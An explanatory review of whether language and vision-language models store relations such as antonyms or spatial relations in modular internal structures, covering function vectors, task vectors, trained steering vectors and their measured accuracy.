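# Whether modular relational knowledge in large models allows reliable control of their reasoning

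## What does it mean for a model's knowledge of a relation to be modular?

A relation maps one item to another. For example, "capital of" maps France to Paris, and "antonym of" maps hot to cold. Large language models learn many such relations from text during training. A capable model given the line "hot : cold, big : ?" will usually answer "small". The line doesn't contain the word "opposite", so the example pair must put the model into some internal state that favours an opposite over a synonym, a rhyme or a French translation. Researchers who study modularity want to know what that state consists of, and in particular whether a small, identifiable part of the model represents "antonym" and whether someone could use that part to make the model apply the relation at will.

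In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as "above" and "carrying" in two models that take in both pictures and text, each with about four billion parameters. They concluded that the models' knowledge of these relations sits in localised internal structures that researchers can extract and improve, and that this finding both clarifies how modular the models are and gives more control over their relational reasoning. But researchers can find such a structure and still fail to control the model through it.

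### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the most popular design, the decoder-only transformer, computes these probabilities. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

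A layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update of a hidden state *h* has two stages:

*h*_mid = *h* + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

*h*_next = *h*_mid + (output of the feed-forward block)

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An attention head copies information between positions. It gives each token so far a weight, takes the weighted sum of their hidden states, multiplies that sum by its own matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the antonym prompt, information about "hot" and "cold" can reach the final position, where the model makes its prediction, only through attention. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix. One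 common interpretation is that the block acts as a memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern and adds a stored vector when the pattern occurs.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the score for "small" splits into contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token, so it makes sense to look for the parts responsible for it. However, each contribution includes only the part's direct effect on the score, and leaves out any effect the part has by changing the input to later layers.

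In-context learning is when a model performs a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) illustrate it with antonyms in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*: after pairs such as "new : old" and "short : long", the query "rich" should produce "poor". Without the pairs (the zero-shot case), little in the prompt favors "poor" over any other word that might follow "rich".

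Injection, also called steering, adds a vector to the model's residual stream and is meant to replace the examples missing from the prompt. The model's own components also write to the residual stream by adding vectors (*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, 2023). Fu and colleagues replace the last token's hidden state *h*, at one chosen layer, with *h* + *v*. If *v* represents "antonym", then the prompt "big :" should lead to "small" without any examples. Researchers usually choose a function vector for *v*, which they build from the outputs of a few attention heads while the model processes example pairs.

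### Five tests

"Modular" has more than one meaning even within network research. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, where groups of nodes are more densely linked internally than to the rest of the network, from functional modularity, where components show some independence and specialisation in what they do. Structural modularity is of limited help in a transformer, because the residual stream links every component to every later one. Functional modularity is what matters for relations, and it can be divided into five questions.

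1. Is the relation localised? A few components carry it, so that silencing them makes the model fail on "big : ?", or supplying their outputs makes it succeed.
2. Are those components separate? They serve antonyms and do little for capitals or addition.
3. Is the structure portable? Something extracted from lists of word pairs also works when the prompt reads "The opposite of big is".
4. Is it combinable? Adding the vector for "antonym" to the vector for "English to French" turns "big" into "petit", or does something else that one could have predicted from the two pieces.
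5. Is it independent? Strengthening, weakening or rewriting the antonym structure leaves the model's other abilities as they were.

This report uses the list and its order to sort the evidence below; neither comes from the literature. Separateness and independence are the easiest to confuse. Separateness concerns what a component does while the model runs normally, whereas independence concerns what else changes when someone intervenes. For example, one attention head might handle both antonyms and translation, yet still allow a change to antonyms that leaves translation intact, provided its outputs for the two tasks point in different directions.

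None of the five has a yes-or-no answer, and the idea that modularity comes in degrees is much older than language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described nearly decomposable systems, in which the interactions among subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then some hours later the cubicles within a room are at about the same temperature while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles into a matrix. When the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and all the others are below some small number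 ε.

It follows that each subsystem of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. The smaller ε is, the more modular the system, and *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) accordingly treats decomposability as a continuum from fully decomposable to fully integrated systems. For a language model, the counterpart of ε would be how much a change to the antonym parts affects everything else.

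Simon's rooms are nearly independent over hours, but over days heat leaking through the walls evens out the temperature of the whole building. Similarly, the effects of a vector added at one layer carry through all the later layers and, if the model goes on to write a paragraph, into every later token. An unintended effect too small to matter in a one-word answer could therefore matter a good deal by the end of a long one. Most experiments on relations look at one-word answers, so they could miss this.

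Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are common because complex things evolve faster out of stable sub-assemblies. A network whose weights all change together during training has no obvious equivalent, which is a further reason for caution. Simon also left open whether the world really is hierarchic or only appears so because we fail to understand the parts that are not. The same doubt applies to any method that looks for a compact vector and finds one, since it may miss whatever does not take that form.

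### What reliable control would require

Suppose we add an antonym vector *v* to *h* with an adjustable strength α, giving *h* + α*v*. We call this control reliable if the injection has the intended effect on nearly every input, at a strength known in advance, with side effects within a stated bound.

Each clause rules out a result that could otherwise pass for success. If the model merely stops giving synonyms, the injection has had an effect but not the intended one. A vector that raises average accuracy from 20% to 80% still fails on one query in five, and the model may have answered some of those queries correctly before. An operator who has to search for the best injection strength α on each new prompt must already know the right answer, which makes the injection hardly necessary. Side effects need not be zero, but someone has to measure them on other tasks and state how much is acceptable.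 What counts as "nearly every" input depends on the use, because some failures that are tolerable in a laboratory tool would be unacceptable in a safeguard.

Simon's second example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind trial and error takes, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, about five hundred attempts are enough, because the thief can set the dials one at a time and leave each in place. If we changed the example so that turning the third dial also moved the seventh slightly, the thief would still know exactly where every dial is, but could no longer use that knowledge to open the safe quickly.

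The same can be true of a relation. Suppose a search finds ten heads whose removal stops the model from giving antonyms. The relation is localised by the first test, but the heads might only detect that the prompt is a list of pairs, whatever the pairs have in common. Removing them would then also stop the model from naming capitals, and amplifying their output would make the model more likely to continue the list but not to choose antonyms.

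Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found something close to this in real models. They looked for the circuit, or set of components responsible for a behaviour, behind each of six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the tenth of the components (heads and feed-forward blocks) with the largest estimated influence. The task's circuit consisted of the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. These components were stable across examples; with one method of estimating influence, the shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components picked out for a single example. But setting the outputs of a task's whole circuit to zero lowered accuracy on that task, on average, by only 0.7 percentage points more than doing the same to another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

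Single neurons were specific to their task but seldom recurred across examples, the opposite of the coarser components. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its score by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons picked out for a given example belonged to the shared set. Addition was a partial exception, because the components found in its circuit but not in the circuit it was paired with accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

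These results do not settle the question for antonyms. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, but none tested a single relation between words, and the models had only two to four billion parameters. Zeroing a whole component is also a coarse intervention, and Li and Subramani say their findings apply less directly to methods, such as injection, that change a direction in the hidden state.

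### Why a direction might succeed where a component fails

The hope that injection can be cleaner than removal depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. An early sign came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025 in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

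If the hypothesis holds, most of the five tests are met almost automatically. Suppose another ability, such as translation, depends on how far the hidden state *h* extends along a direction *w*, measured by the product *w*·*h*. Injecting α*v* changes this product to *w*·*h* + α(*w*·*v*). When *v* is at right angles to *w*, the second term is zero and translation is unaffected, so the test of independence is met. Two vectors add up without interfering, so they are combinable. And since *v* does not depend on *h*, the same vector should work in any prompt. Kang and colleagues use similar reasoning when they propose that adding vectors for basic relations could produce relations that nobody extracted. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis the basis for steering, because a feature with a single direction can be controlled directly, and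 adds that steering often works in practice even when the hypothesis holds only partly.

Antonyms show that controlling a relation with a vector cannot be quite as simple as word arithmetic suggests. If adding one fixed vector *v* turned every word into its opposite, then hot + *v* = cold and cold + *v* = hot, which forces *v* to be zero. An antonym vector must instead specify the task and leave later layers to look up the answer. The task may be encoded linearly even though the lookup is nonlinear.

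How much of the hypothesis is true depends on the version, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false, as shown by counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost unfalsifiable, because any failed case can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the test data. Findings about relations support this. In earlier work they cite, a linear map captured how models get from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive, although the models had learned both relations well. Later work linked the difference to how often the two items occur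 together in the training text.

Their other demand matters more for control. Showing that a feature can be read from the hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it there, which only intervention can test. A simple classifier might recover "this is an antonym task" from a hidden state with high accuracy even though the later layers use different information. Adding the classifier's direction to the hidden state would then have no effect.

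The mathematical results that derive linear structure from how models are trained cover only the final layer. But experiments mostly find that injection works best in the middle layers, and according to Lee and colleagues, nobody has yet explained why linear structure should be clearer there.

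## How is the vector for a relation found and injected?

To inject a relation, researchers need a vector that represents it, and they can look for it in the hidden state of a model that is already applying the relation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried this on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They gave it lists of antonym pairs, each list ending in a query word, and averaged the last token's hidden state at layer 12 over many lists. Then they added the average to the hidden state of a prompt that contained a new word and no examples. GPT-J named the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

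The average state must therefore contain some information about the task, but it also contains whatever else the model has computed by layer 12, such as the fact that the prompt is a list. Todd and colleagues wanted a more effective vector, so they looked for the attention heads that bring the relation to the last token.

### Ranking the heads

The method is causal mediation analysis, which changes one component of a running model at a time and measures the effect on the output. It was applied only to attention heads, because only these move information between tokens.

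They started with good prompts, each containing ten pairs that share a relation *t*, followed by a query. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. For every head *j*, they recorded its output *a*(*j*, *p*) at the last token of each prompt *p* and averaged over *n* = 100 prompts:

*ā*(*j*, *t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*j*, *p*)

Next they scrambled the examples by matching inputs with outputs at random, so that "hot" might come with "small" and "big" with "cold". A scrambled prompt *q* shows no consistent relation, which makes the model less likely to give the right answer *y*. While the model ran on such a prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts and let everything else run as usual. The resulting change in the probability of *y* is the head's causal indirect effect:

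CIE(*j*, *q*) = P(*y* | *q*, with head *j* set to *ā*(*j*, *t*)) − P(*y* | *q*)

The average indirect effect (AIE) is this number averaged over the scrambled prompts for each task, and then over all tasks. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 25 scrambled prompts for each of 18 tasks, so testing all 448 heads takes about 200,000 interventions.

Finally, they took the ten heads with the highest AIE, summed those heads' average outputs for the relation, and added the sum to the last token's hidden state at one layer of a prompt without examples:

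*v*(*t*) = Σ *ā*(*j*, *t*), over the ten chosen heads

The sum *v*(*t*) is the function vector. For larger models, the sum includes more heads, with 20 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion one, about 2% of the heads in each. In GPT-J, the chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and they attend mainly to the outputs of the examples ("cold", "small") and much less to the inputs.

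The scrambled prompts determine which heads score high enough to go into the vector. They keep the layout of the good prompts and the same kinds of words, from which a model can partly infer the task. On six representative tasks, GPT-J still answered 39% of scrambled prompts correctly, against 5.5% of prompts with no examples. A head that only carries information about the list-of-pairs format should therefore score low, since the scrambled prompt already supplies that information. However, the vector contains the entire average output of each selected head, including any information about layout.

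The ranking can also miss heads because it tests them one at a time. If two heads restore the right answer only when both carry the relation, neither will score well alone.

In an ordinary run, each head writes to the residual stream at its own layer, whereas injecting the function vector adds all ten heads' outputs at once. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that nearby layers share a common vector space, since each adds to the same running sum, and that researchers had previously swapped adjacent layers with little effect.

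### An example with invented numbers

For example, a toy model might have four heads, A to D, and hidden states of three numbers. On two good antonym prompts, head B outputs (1.0, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), so its average output is (0.8, 0.3, 0.1).

On a scrambled prompt that ends in "rich", the model gives "poor" a probability of 0.10. When we swap in head B's average, the probability rises to 0.34, an indirect effect of 0.24. On a second scrambled prompt the right answer goes from 0.06 to 0.22, an effect of 0.16. Head B's mean effect for antonyms is then 0.20. Suppose the same steps for the other heads, and for a second relation, give these values:

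| Head | Effect, antonyms | Effect, capitals | Average (AIE) | Average output on antonym prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) |
| C | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | (−0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
| D | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | (0.4, −0.6, 0.0) |

If we keep the two heads with the highest AIE, B and C, the antonym vector is (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) + (−0.2, 0.5, 0.3) = (0.6, 0.8, 0.4). We then give the model the word "young" with no examples. Its hidden state at the chosen layer is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and adding the antonym vector changes it to (1.1, −0.2, 2.4). The remaining layers run on the new state. If the injection works, the probability of "old" goes up, say from 0.02 to 0.45.

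Head D does more for antonyms than head C, but it isn't selected because it slightly hurts performance on capitals. Fu and colleagues rank the heads separately for each relation, so they would pick B and D for antonyms and get (1.2, −0.3, 0.1), a very different vector from the same model and prompts. Todd and colleagues use one set of heads for all relations, so their antonym and capital vectors differ only in what those heads output. We therefore can't tell from their extraction procedure alone whether antonyms have heads of their own.

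### Two other recipes

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, skip the search for heads and take the whole hidden state. They treat in-context learning as two stages. In the first *L* layers, the model compresses the examples *S* into a task vector θ. In the remaining layers, it applies θ to the query *x*. If *T* is the full model and *f* is the later stage, then

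*T*(*S*, *x*) = *f*(*x*; θ(*S*))

This assumes that θ doesn't depend on the query and that the later layers don't attend to the examples. The architecture doesn't guarantee either assumption, since attention gives every layer access to the query and the examples.

Hendel and colleagues ended the list of examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and used the arrow's hidden state at layer *L* as θ, so that θ would not contain the real query. They also tried blocking attention to the query, but this worked poorly. To keep the examples out of the later stage, they ran the model on just a new query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state at layer *L* with θ. This discards whatever the model had stored at the arrow, so the later layers must retrieve the query word again through attention.

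They then tested both assumptions. They extracted 50 vectors for each task from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, varying the examples and the dummy query, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. They also showed the model examples of one task while injecting the vector of another. With examples of "next letter" in the prompt and the vector for "to uppercase" injected at the arrow, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. For two other conflicting pairs of tasks, it followed the injected vector 78% and 95% of the time. So the model relied mostly on θ even when the prompt contained contrary examples, at least on simple tasks with one-token answers.

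Hendel and colleagues don't explain how a model builds or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood and conjectures that the vector forms as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

The other common recipe is the mean difference. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, averages the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with correct examples, and subtracts the average over 15 prompts without any:

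*v* = mean(*h*, with examples) − mean(*h*, zero-shot)

He then adds α*v* to the hidden state of a new prompt. He calls *v* a function vector too, although he computes it without selecting attention heads.

The subtraction removes whatever the two kinds of prompt have in common. With invented numbers again, suppose the average state is (1.2, 0.4, 2.1) with examples and (0.5, −0.1, 2.0) without. The difference is (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), so the large third number nearly vanishes. Adding the raw average, as in the GPT-J test at layer 12, would roughly double that third number in every prompt. The subtraction leaves everything that examples change, which includes more than the relation. A prompt with examples is also longer and shows the model what kind of word to answer with. In this respect, scrambled examples are a better comparison than no examples, since they have the same layout and vocabulary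 as the intact ones.

| Recipe | What goes into the vector | How it enters the new run | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Average outputs of a few selected heads | Added | A few heads carry the relation, and their outputs can be summed at one layer |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | The whole hidden state after a dummy query | Replaces the state | The task state is independent of the query, and later layers don't need the examples |
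| Mean difference (Nadaf) | Average state with examples minus average state without | Added, times α | What the examples change is mainly the relation |

Todd and colleagues compared their function vectors with plain layer averages on GPT-J. On prompts without examples, the function vectors scored 57.5% over six tasks, against 9.5% for the layer averages. Some of the gap could come from the choice of layer. They injected both at layer 9, which they had found worked well for function vectors, but the plain antonym average scored 24.3% when they injected it at layer 12.

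### Layer, number of heads and strength

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if injecting it gives accuracy close to that of a prompt with worked examples and above that of a prompt without them. Whether a vector meets this standard depends heavily on a few settings that the formulas don't specify.

The most important choice is the layer at which to inject the vector. Todd and colleagues inject it at about a third of the model's depth. In later layers the effect drops sharply to almost nothing, which they take as evidence that the vector sets off some computation in the layers that follow, and that a late injection leaves too few of them. If the vector simply raised the scores of likely answers, it would work just as well near the end, because the residual stream carries anything added to it through to the output.

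The sources agree that the vector should not be injected too late, but they differ on which layer to use. Nadaf finds that mean-difference vectors work best at layers 2 to 8, in models with 32 or 42 layers. Kang and colleagues use layer 12 in all four of their models, because the original function vectors scored highest there. Fu and colleagues train and inject at layer 19 for synthetic images and at layer 8 for photographs. Both sets include "above", "below", "left of" and "right of", so the best layer evidently depends on more than the relation.

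The number of heads matters less. In GPT-J, accuracy levels off at about ten heads for most tasks, though some tasks gain from more. Fu and colleagues tried 1 to 50 heads and found a peak between roughly 6 and 12, followed by a decline, which they attribute to noise from less relevant heads. If the outputs are summed, vector length could also explain the decline, because each extra head usually makes the vector longer and fifty heads may push the hidden state too far.

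The methods also differ in how strongly they inject the vector. Todd and colleagues add the sum without scaling it. Fu and colleagues give the same formula but describe averaging the ten heads in their experiments, which would produce a vector in the same direction and a tenth as long. Nadaf tries eight values of α from 0.5 to 5, then searches more finely around the best one. Hendel and colleagues replace the state instead of adding to it, so they have no strength to set.

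Choosing among so many settings on the test data tends to inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose 20 combinations of layer and strength all have a true accuracy of 60%, and we measure each on 50 test words (again, these numbers are invented). Each measurement has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average measure about 73%, which is 13 points too high. In practice the settings share the same test words, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. It grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of test words.

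The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of words and measure accuracy on another. Hendel and colleagues choose *L* on a separate development set. Todd and colleagues mostly use the layer a third of the way through the model for every task, which leaves little room to tune for any single relation. Fu and colleagues don't say which images they used to compare layers and numbers of heads. Nadaf reports the best accuracy across all strengths and layers. For a 32-layer model, that could mean 256 combinations even before the finer search, on tasks with 60 to 95 word pairs each. The best accuracy shows that some setting works, which may be enough for studying the model's mechanism. But reliable control requires a setting fixed in advance to work on new inputs, and the best accuracy overstates how well it would.

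### Training the vector

Every method so far extracts the vector from the model's own activity. Kang and colleagues then improve it by training, which they call fine-tuning, and Fu and colleagues do the same for relations in images. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, this training changes only the vector.

Kang and colleagues start with *v* equal to the extracted function vector and add it at layer 12 while the model reads a query word *x* with no examples. They compare the model's prediction with the right answer *y* using a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

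*L*(*v*) = −log P(*y* | *x*, *h* + *v*) + λ‖*v*‖

The first term is the cross-entropy for a single right answer. It equals 2.30 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.10, and 0.80 when the probability is 0.45. The second term penalises long vectors, and λ sets how strongly. The training program calculates how a small change to each number in *v* would affect the loss, adjusts all the numbers in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next word pair. Kang and colleagues made 5 to 25 passes over the training pairs, depending on the model. Fu and colleagues use the same loss without the length penalty, averaged over 1,000 synthetic images or 2,113 photographs.

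The vectors for some relations can be learned from very few pairs. For 79 abstract relations such as "object to component" and "cause to effect", Kang and colleagues trained on ten pairs each and tested on other pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of their models, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 unknown values are learned from ten pairs.

Kang and colleagues lean towards the view that training revealed a structure the model already had, rather than adding one, and they describe their method as distilling relational knowledge from the model. There is a good argument for this. Ten word pairs can't teach a model the vocabulary of a relation, and the frozen weights can't store anything new. If the trained vector makes the model answer correctly for words outside the training set, the knowledge linking those words must already have been in the weights.

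But that argument concerns the stored associations and doesn't establish that the model itself uses the vector. A model may store the fact that "poor" is the opposite of "rich" without ever using this particular vector when it works out antonyms unaided. Training can produce any vector that leads to right answers, even through a process the model doesn't normally use.

Two details make this worry more serious. For the 79 abstract relations, Kang and colleagues had too few pairs to extract a vector for each, so they extracted one for each of ten broad types and used it as the starting point for every relation of that type. Any difference between the final vectors for "object to component" and "mass to portion" must therefore have come from training. Fu and colleagues report that, in the Qwen3-VL model, training the vector raised accuracy on unfamiliar objects from 23.3% to 72.2%, whereas four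 worked examples gave only 21.3%. An extracted vector is supposed to reproduce the state that examples create, so a vector that is more than three times as accurate as the examples is doing something else, even if it draws only on knowledge the model already had.

One control is to run the same training from random numbers instead of the extracted vector. If the random start does as well with the same data and the same number of passes, the result comes from the training and the search for heads was unnecessary. If it fails however long it is trained, the extracted vector must contain something that is hard to learn from a random start.

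Fu and colleagues report no control in which training starts from random values, but Kang and colleagues ran one. The vectors trained from random values did worse on average than those trained from function vectors, and in the larger models they needed more training to come close. Kang and colleagues conclude that starting from the extracted function vector is a key factor in their vectors' performance. Their result also fits a weaker claim, that the function vector is a good starting point but longer training from a different one would work nearly as well.

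To decide between these, one could train from both kinds of starting point until accuracy stops rising, then compare the finished vectors' directions as well as their scores. If the vectors all point the same way, the model probably has one preferred direction for the relation. If they point in different directions and work equally well, training has found several ways to trigger the same lookup, and there is no reason to treat any one of them as the model's own representation. Earlier work on steering, cited by Nadaf, found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour, so the second outcome is a real possibility.

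## How well does injection work when the test resembles the source?

The easiest test of a function vector uses a prompt much like the ones the vector was extracted from. The test prompt ("Q: big, A:") has the same layout and tests the same relation with a one-word answer, but it has a new query and no worked examples. A vector that fails this test is unlikely to work in a different kind of prompt or a longer piece of reasoning.

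### Extracted vectors on word tasks

Todd and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on six tasks: giving a word's opposite, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, forming past tenses, and forming plurals. Injection raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with injection averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

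These percentages cover only the queries that each model answers correctly when the prompt contains ten worked examples. So in GPT-J, the vector produced the correct answer for somewhat more than half of the queries that ten examples did. GPT-J's results were almost the same on the unfiltered test set, which suggests that the filter did not inflate them by leaving out hard words.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In a separate experiment on GPT-J, the function vectors scored 83.2% on capitals, 70.5% on capitalisation, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. The vector had little effect at any layer on four other tasks: giving a synonym, judging whether a film review is positive, naming an athlete's sport, and changing a word's first letter to lower case. When given examples, GPT-J does better on all four than it would by always choosing the most common answer. Evidently a model can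 pick up a task from examples even when the average output of these ten heads isn't enough to reproduce it.

A high score doesn't always show that the vector specifies the relation. A vector that only favoured the names of capital cities would still often produce "Paris" after "France", because the model already associates France with Paris more than with Rome. To test for this, Todd and colleagues converted each function vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary, then built a new vector that matched the scores of the top 100 words and injected that instead. For capitals, the new vector scored 58.1%, so favouring the right kind of word may explain much of the original's success. For antonyms it scored only 4.8%, presumably because almost any adjective is the opposite of something, so no short list of words helps. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 words brought antonyms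 back to 39.6%, so the useful information may lie in small adjustments to very many words. The original score of 48.2% on antonyms is therefore better evidence that a vector represents the relation than the 83.2% on capitals.

### What training adds

Kang and colleagues repeated the test with extracted and trained vectors in four language models, the newest from 2024. For simple relations such as antonyms and capitals, they counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked it highest. For the 79 abstract relations, such as "cause to effect", they accepted the right word anywhere in the top five.

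| Model | Simple relations: no injection | Extracted vector | Trained vector | Abstract relations: no injection | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) | 1.4% | 16.7% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.1% | 54.1% | 87.2% | 8.8% | 30.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat (7 billion) | 13.3% | 68.5% | 88.8% | 8.2% | 42.8% | 65.9% |
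| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion) | 2.8% | 65.9% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 32.7% | 60.8% |

Training helps in every row. On simple relations, extraction accounts for most of the total gain in the three larger models, but training accounts for about three quarters of the gain in GPT-2. On abstract relations, training contributes more than extraction in every model except Llama 2.

Kang and colleagues describe the training set as about 20 word pairs, but the number varied by relation. They used ten pairs for each abstract relation and a tenth of the available pairs for each of the others, which came to between 18 and 987. The abstract relations had only three to five test pairs each, so a single word could move a relation's score by 20 points or more. The averages over all 79 relations are informative, but the scores for individual relations are much less so.

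Training the vector helped much less when the prompt already showed the layout. Kang and colleagues also injected both the extracted and the trained vectors into prompts with ten scrambled examples, which still show the layout. In GPT-J, the extracted vector scored 83.7% on these prompts and the trained one 88.1%, a gain of about 4 points, compared with 33 on bare queries. In GPT-2, training added 5 points on the scrambled prompts and 45 on bare queries. The extracted vector seems to specify most simple relations well enough once the prompt supplies the layout. If so, the large gains on bare queries come mainly from making up for the missing layout and less from a better representation of the relation.

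The results were similar on three classification tasks, in which the model had to label a film review as positive or negative, sort a news story into one of four categories, or choose one of five lettered answers. Trained vectors raised GPT-2's average accuracy from 0.01% to 61.8%. But if the labels are equally common, random guessing among the valid ones would average about 32%, so about half the improvement could come from learning which words count as answers. In Llama 3.1, the extracted vectors lowered average accuracy from 23.7% to 9.8%, while the trained vectors raised it to 79.8%.

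Kang and colleagues also compared their vectors with other ways of steering GPT-J, all injected at layer 15. The trained vectors scored 75.2%, while the original function vectors scored 42.3%, or 45.7% with an average activation subtracted. A simpler method, which builds the vector from the model's activations on the name of the relation (such as "Plural"), reached about 18%. The comparison was uneven because only the trained vectors used correct answers to bare queries. It shows that such data are useful, but not that fine-tuning is a better way to locate the relation inside the model.

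*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) trains task vectors directly instead of extracting them. The trained vectors are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and token positions, even in prompts that already contain examples. Extracted function vectors lose almost all their effect when injected in later layers. If trained vectors work in those same layers, the loss is due at least partly to the extracted vectors rather than to a limit on the depth at which the model can apply a relation.

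### Agreement with human judgments

Accuracy should improve when researchers train for it, so Kang and colleagues looked for a benefit they had not trained for. They used two earlier experiments in which people judged how similar the relations in different word pairs were. People consider black : white more like happy : sad than like happy : joyful. They gave the model each word pair followed by an empty query, injected a vector at layer 12, and recorded the outputs of the attention heads at layer 13. Then they calculated how much these outputs differed between every two word pairs and correlated these differences with the human judgments.

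In GPT-J, the correlation for the first experiment rose from 0.42 without injection to 0.78 with the extracted vectors and 0.79 with the trained ones. For the second, it rose from 0.61 to 0.67 and 0.83. Trained vectors gave the highest correlation in all four models, though the advantage was sometimes small. In Llama 2, the correlation for one experiment was 0.73 without injection, 0.66 with the extracted vectors, and 0.75 with the trained ones.

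However, the injection itself may produce much of this agreement. After the researchers inject the extracted vectors, the model's activity sorts tightly by relation type, which suggests that each word pair received the vector for its own relation. The researchers add this vector to the hidden state just before layer 13 reads it. Two word pairs that receive the same vector will look more alike for that reason alone, and people also tend to judge them alike because they share a relation. The vectors in effect give the model the researchers' own relation labels. The trained vectors give one label for each of the 79 relations, while the extracted ones cover only ten broad types.

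A simple control would be to assign a random vector to each relation and repeat the measurement. If the correlation rose nearly as much, we could learn little from the human judgments about what the vectors contain.

### Relations in pictures

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Spatial Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) first applied the method to pictures, using one model, OpenFlamingo-4B, and 201 photographs. The 2026 version of the paper adds a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and uses over 5,600 photographs. Both models combine an image encoder with a language model, and the method injects the vectors into the language model.

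Each synthetic scene contains six cut-out objects. A query object, for example a cup, stands near the middle, with one object directly above it, one below, one to the left and one to the right. The sixth object is at least 300 pixels from all the others, in a picture 800 pixels wide. Given the picture and the word "cup", the model has to name the object in the intended relation to the cup. Fu and colleagues used 4,000 of these scenes to extract the vectors, 1,000 to train them and 1,000 to test them.

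The photographs come from GQA, a collection whose annotations record objects and their relations. Fu and colleagues chose 4,226 for seven spatial relations, including "behind" and "next to", and 1,413 for five "agentic" ones (carrying, holding, riding, sitting on and wearing). They selected photographs in which each object appears only once and takes up 5% to 30% of the picture, which removes many of the difficulties of ordinary scenes. They used half of each set for extraction and training and the other half for testing.

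In both models, only a few heads in the intermediate layers had a consistently high indirect effect. Extraction prompts with two, four and eight examples gave similar accuracy. On the photographs, the trained vectors gave more than twice the accuracy of a prompt without examples, and they also did better than the extracted vectors or a prompt with four worked examples.

The most revealing results come from 1,000 synthetic scenes with ten objects that appeared in none of the extraction or training scenes:

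| Model | Four worked examples | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

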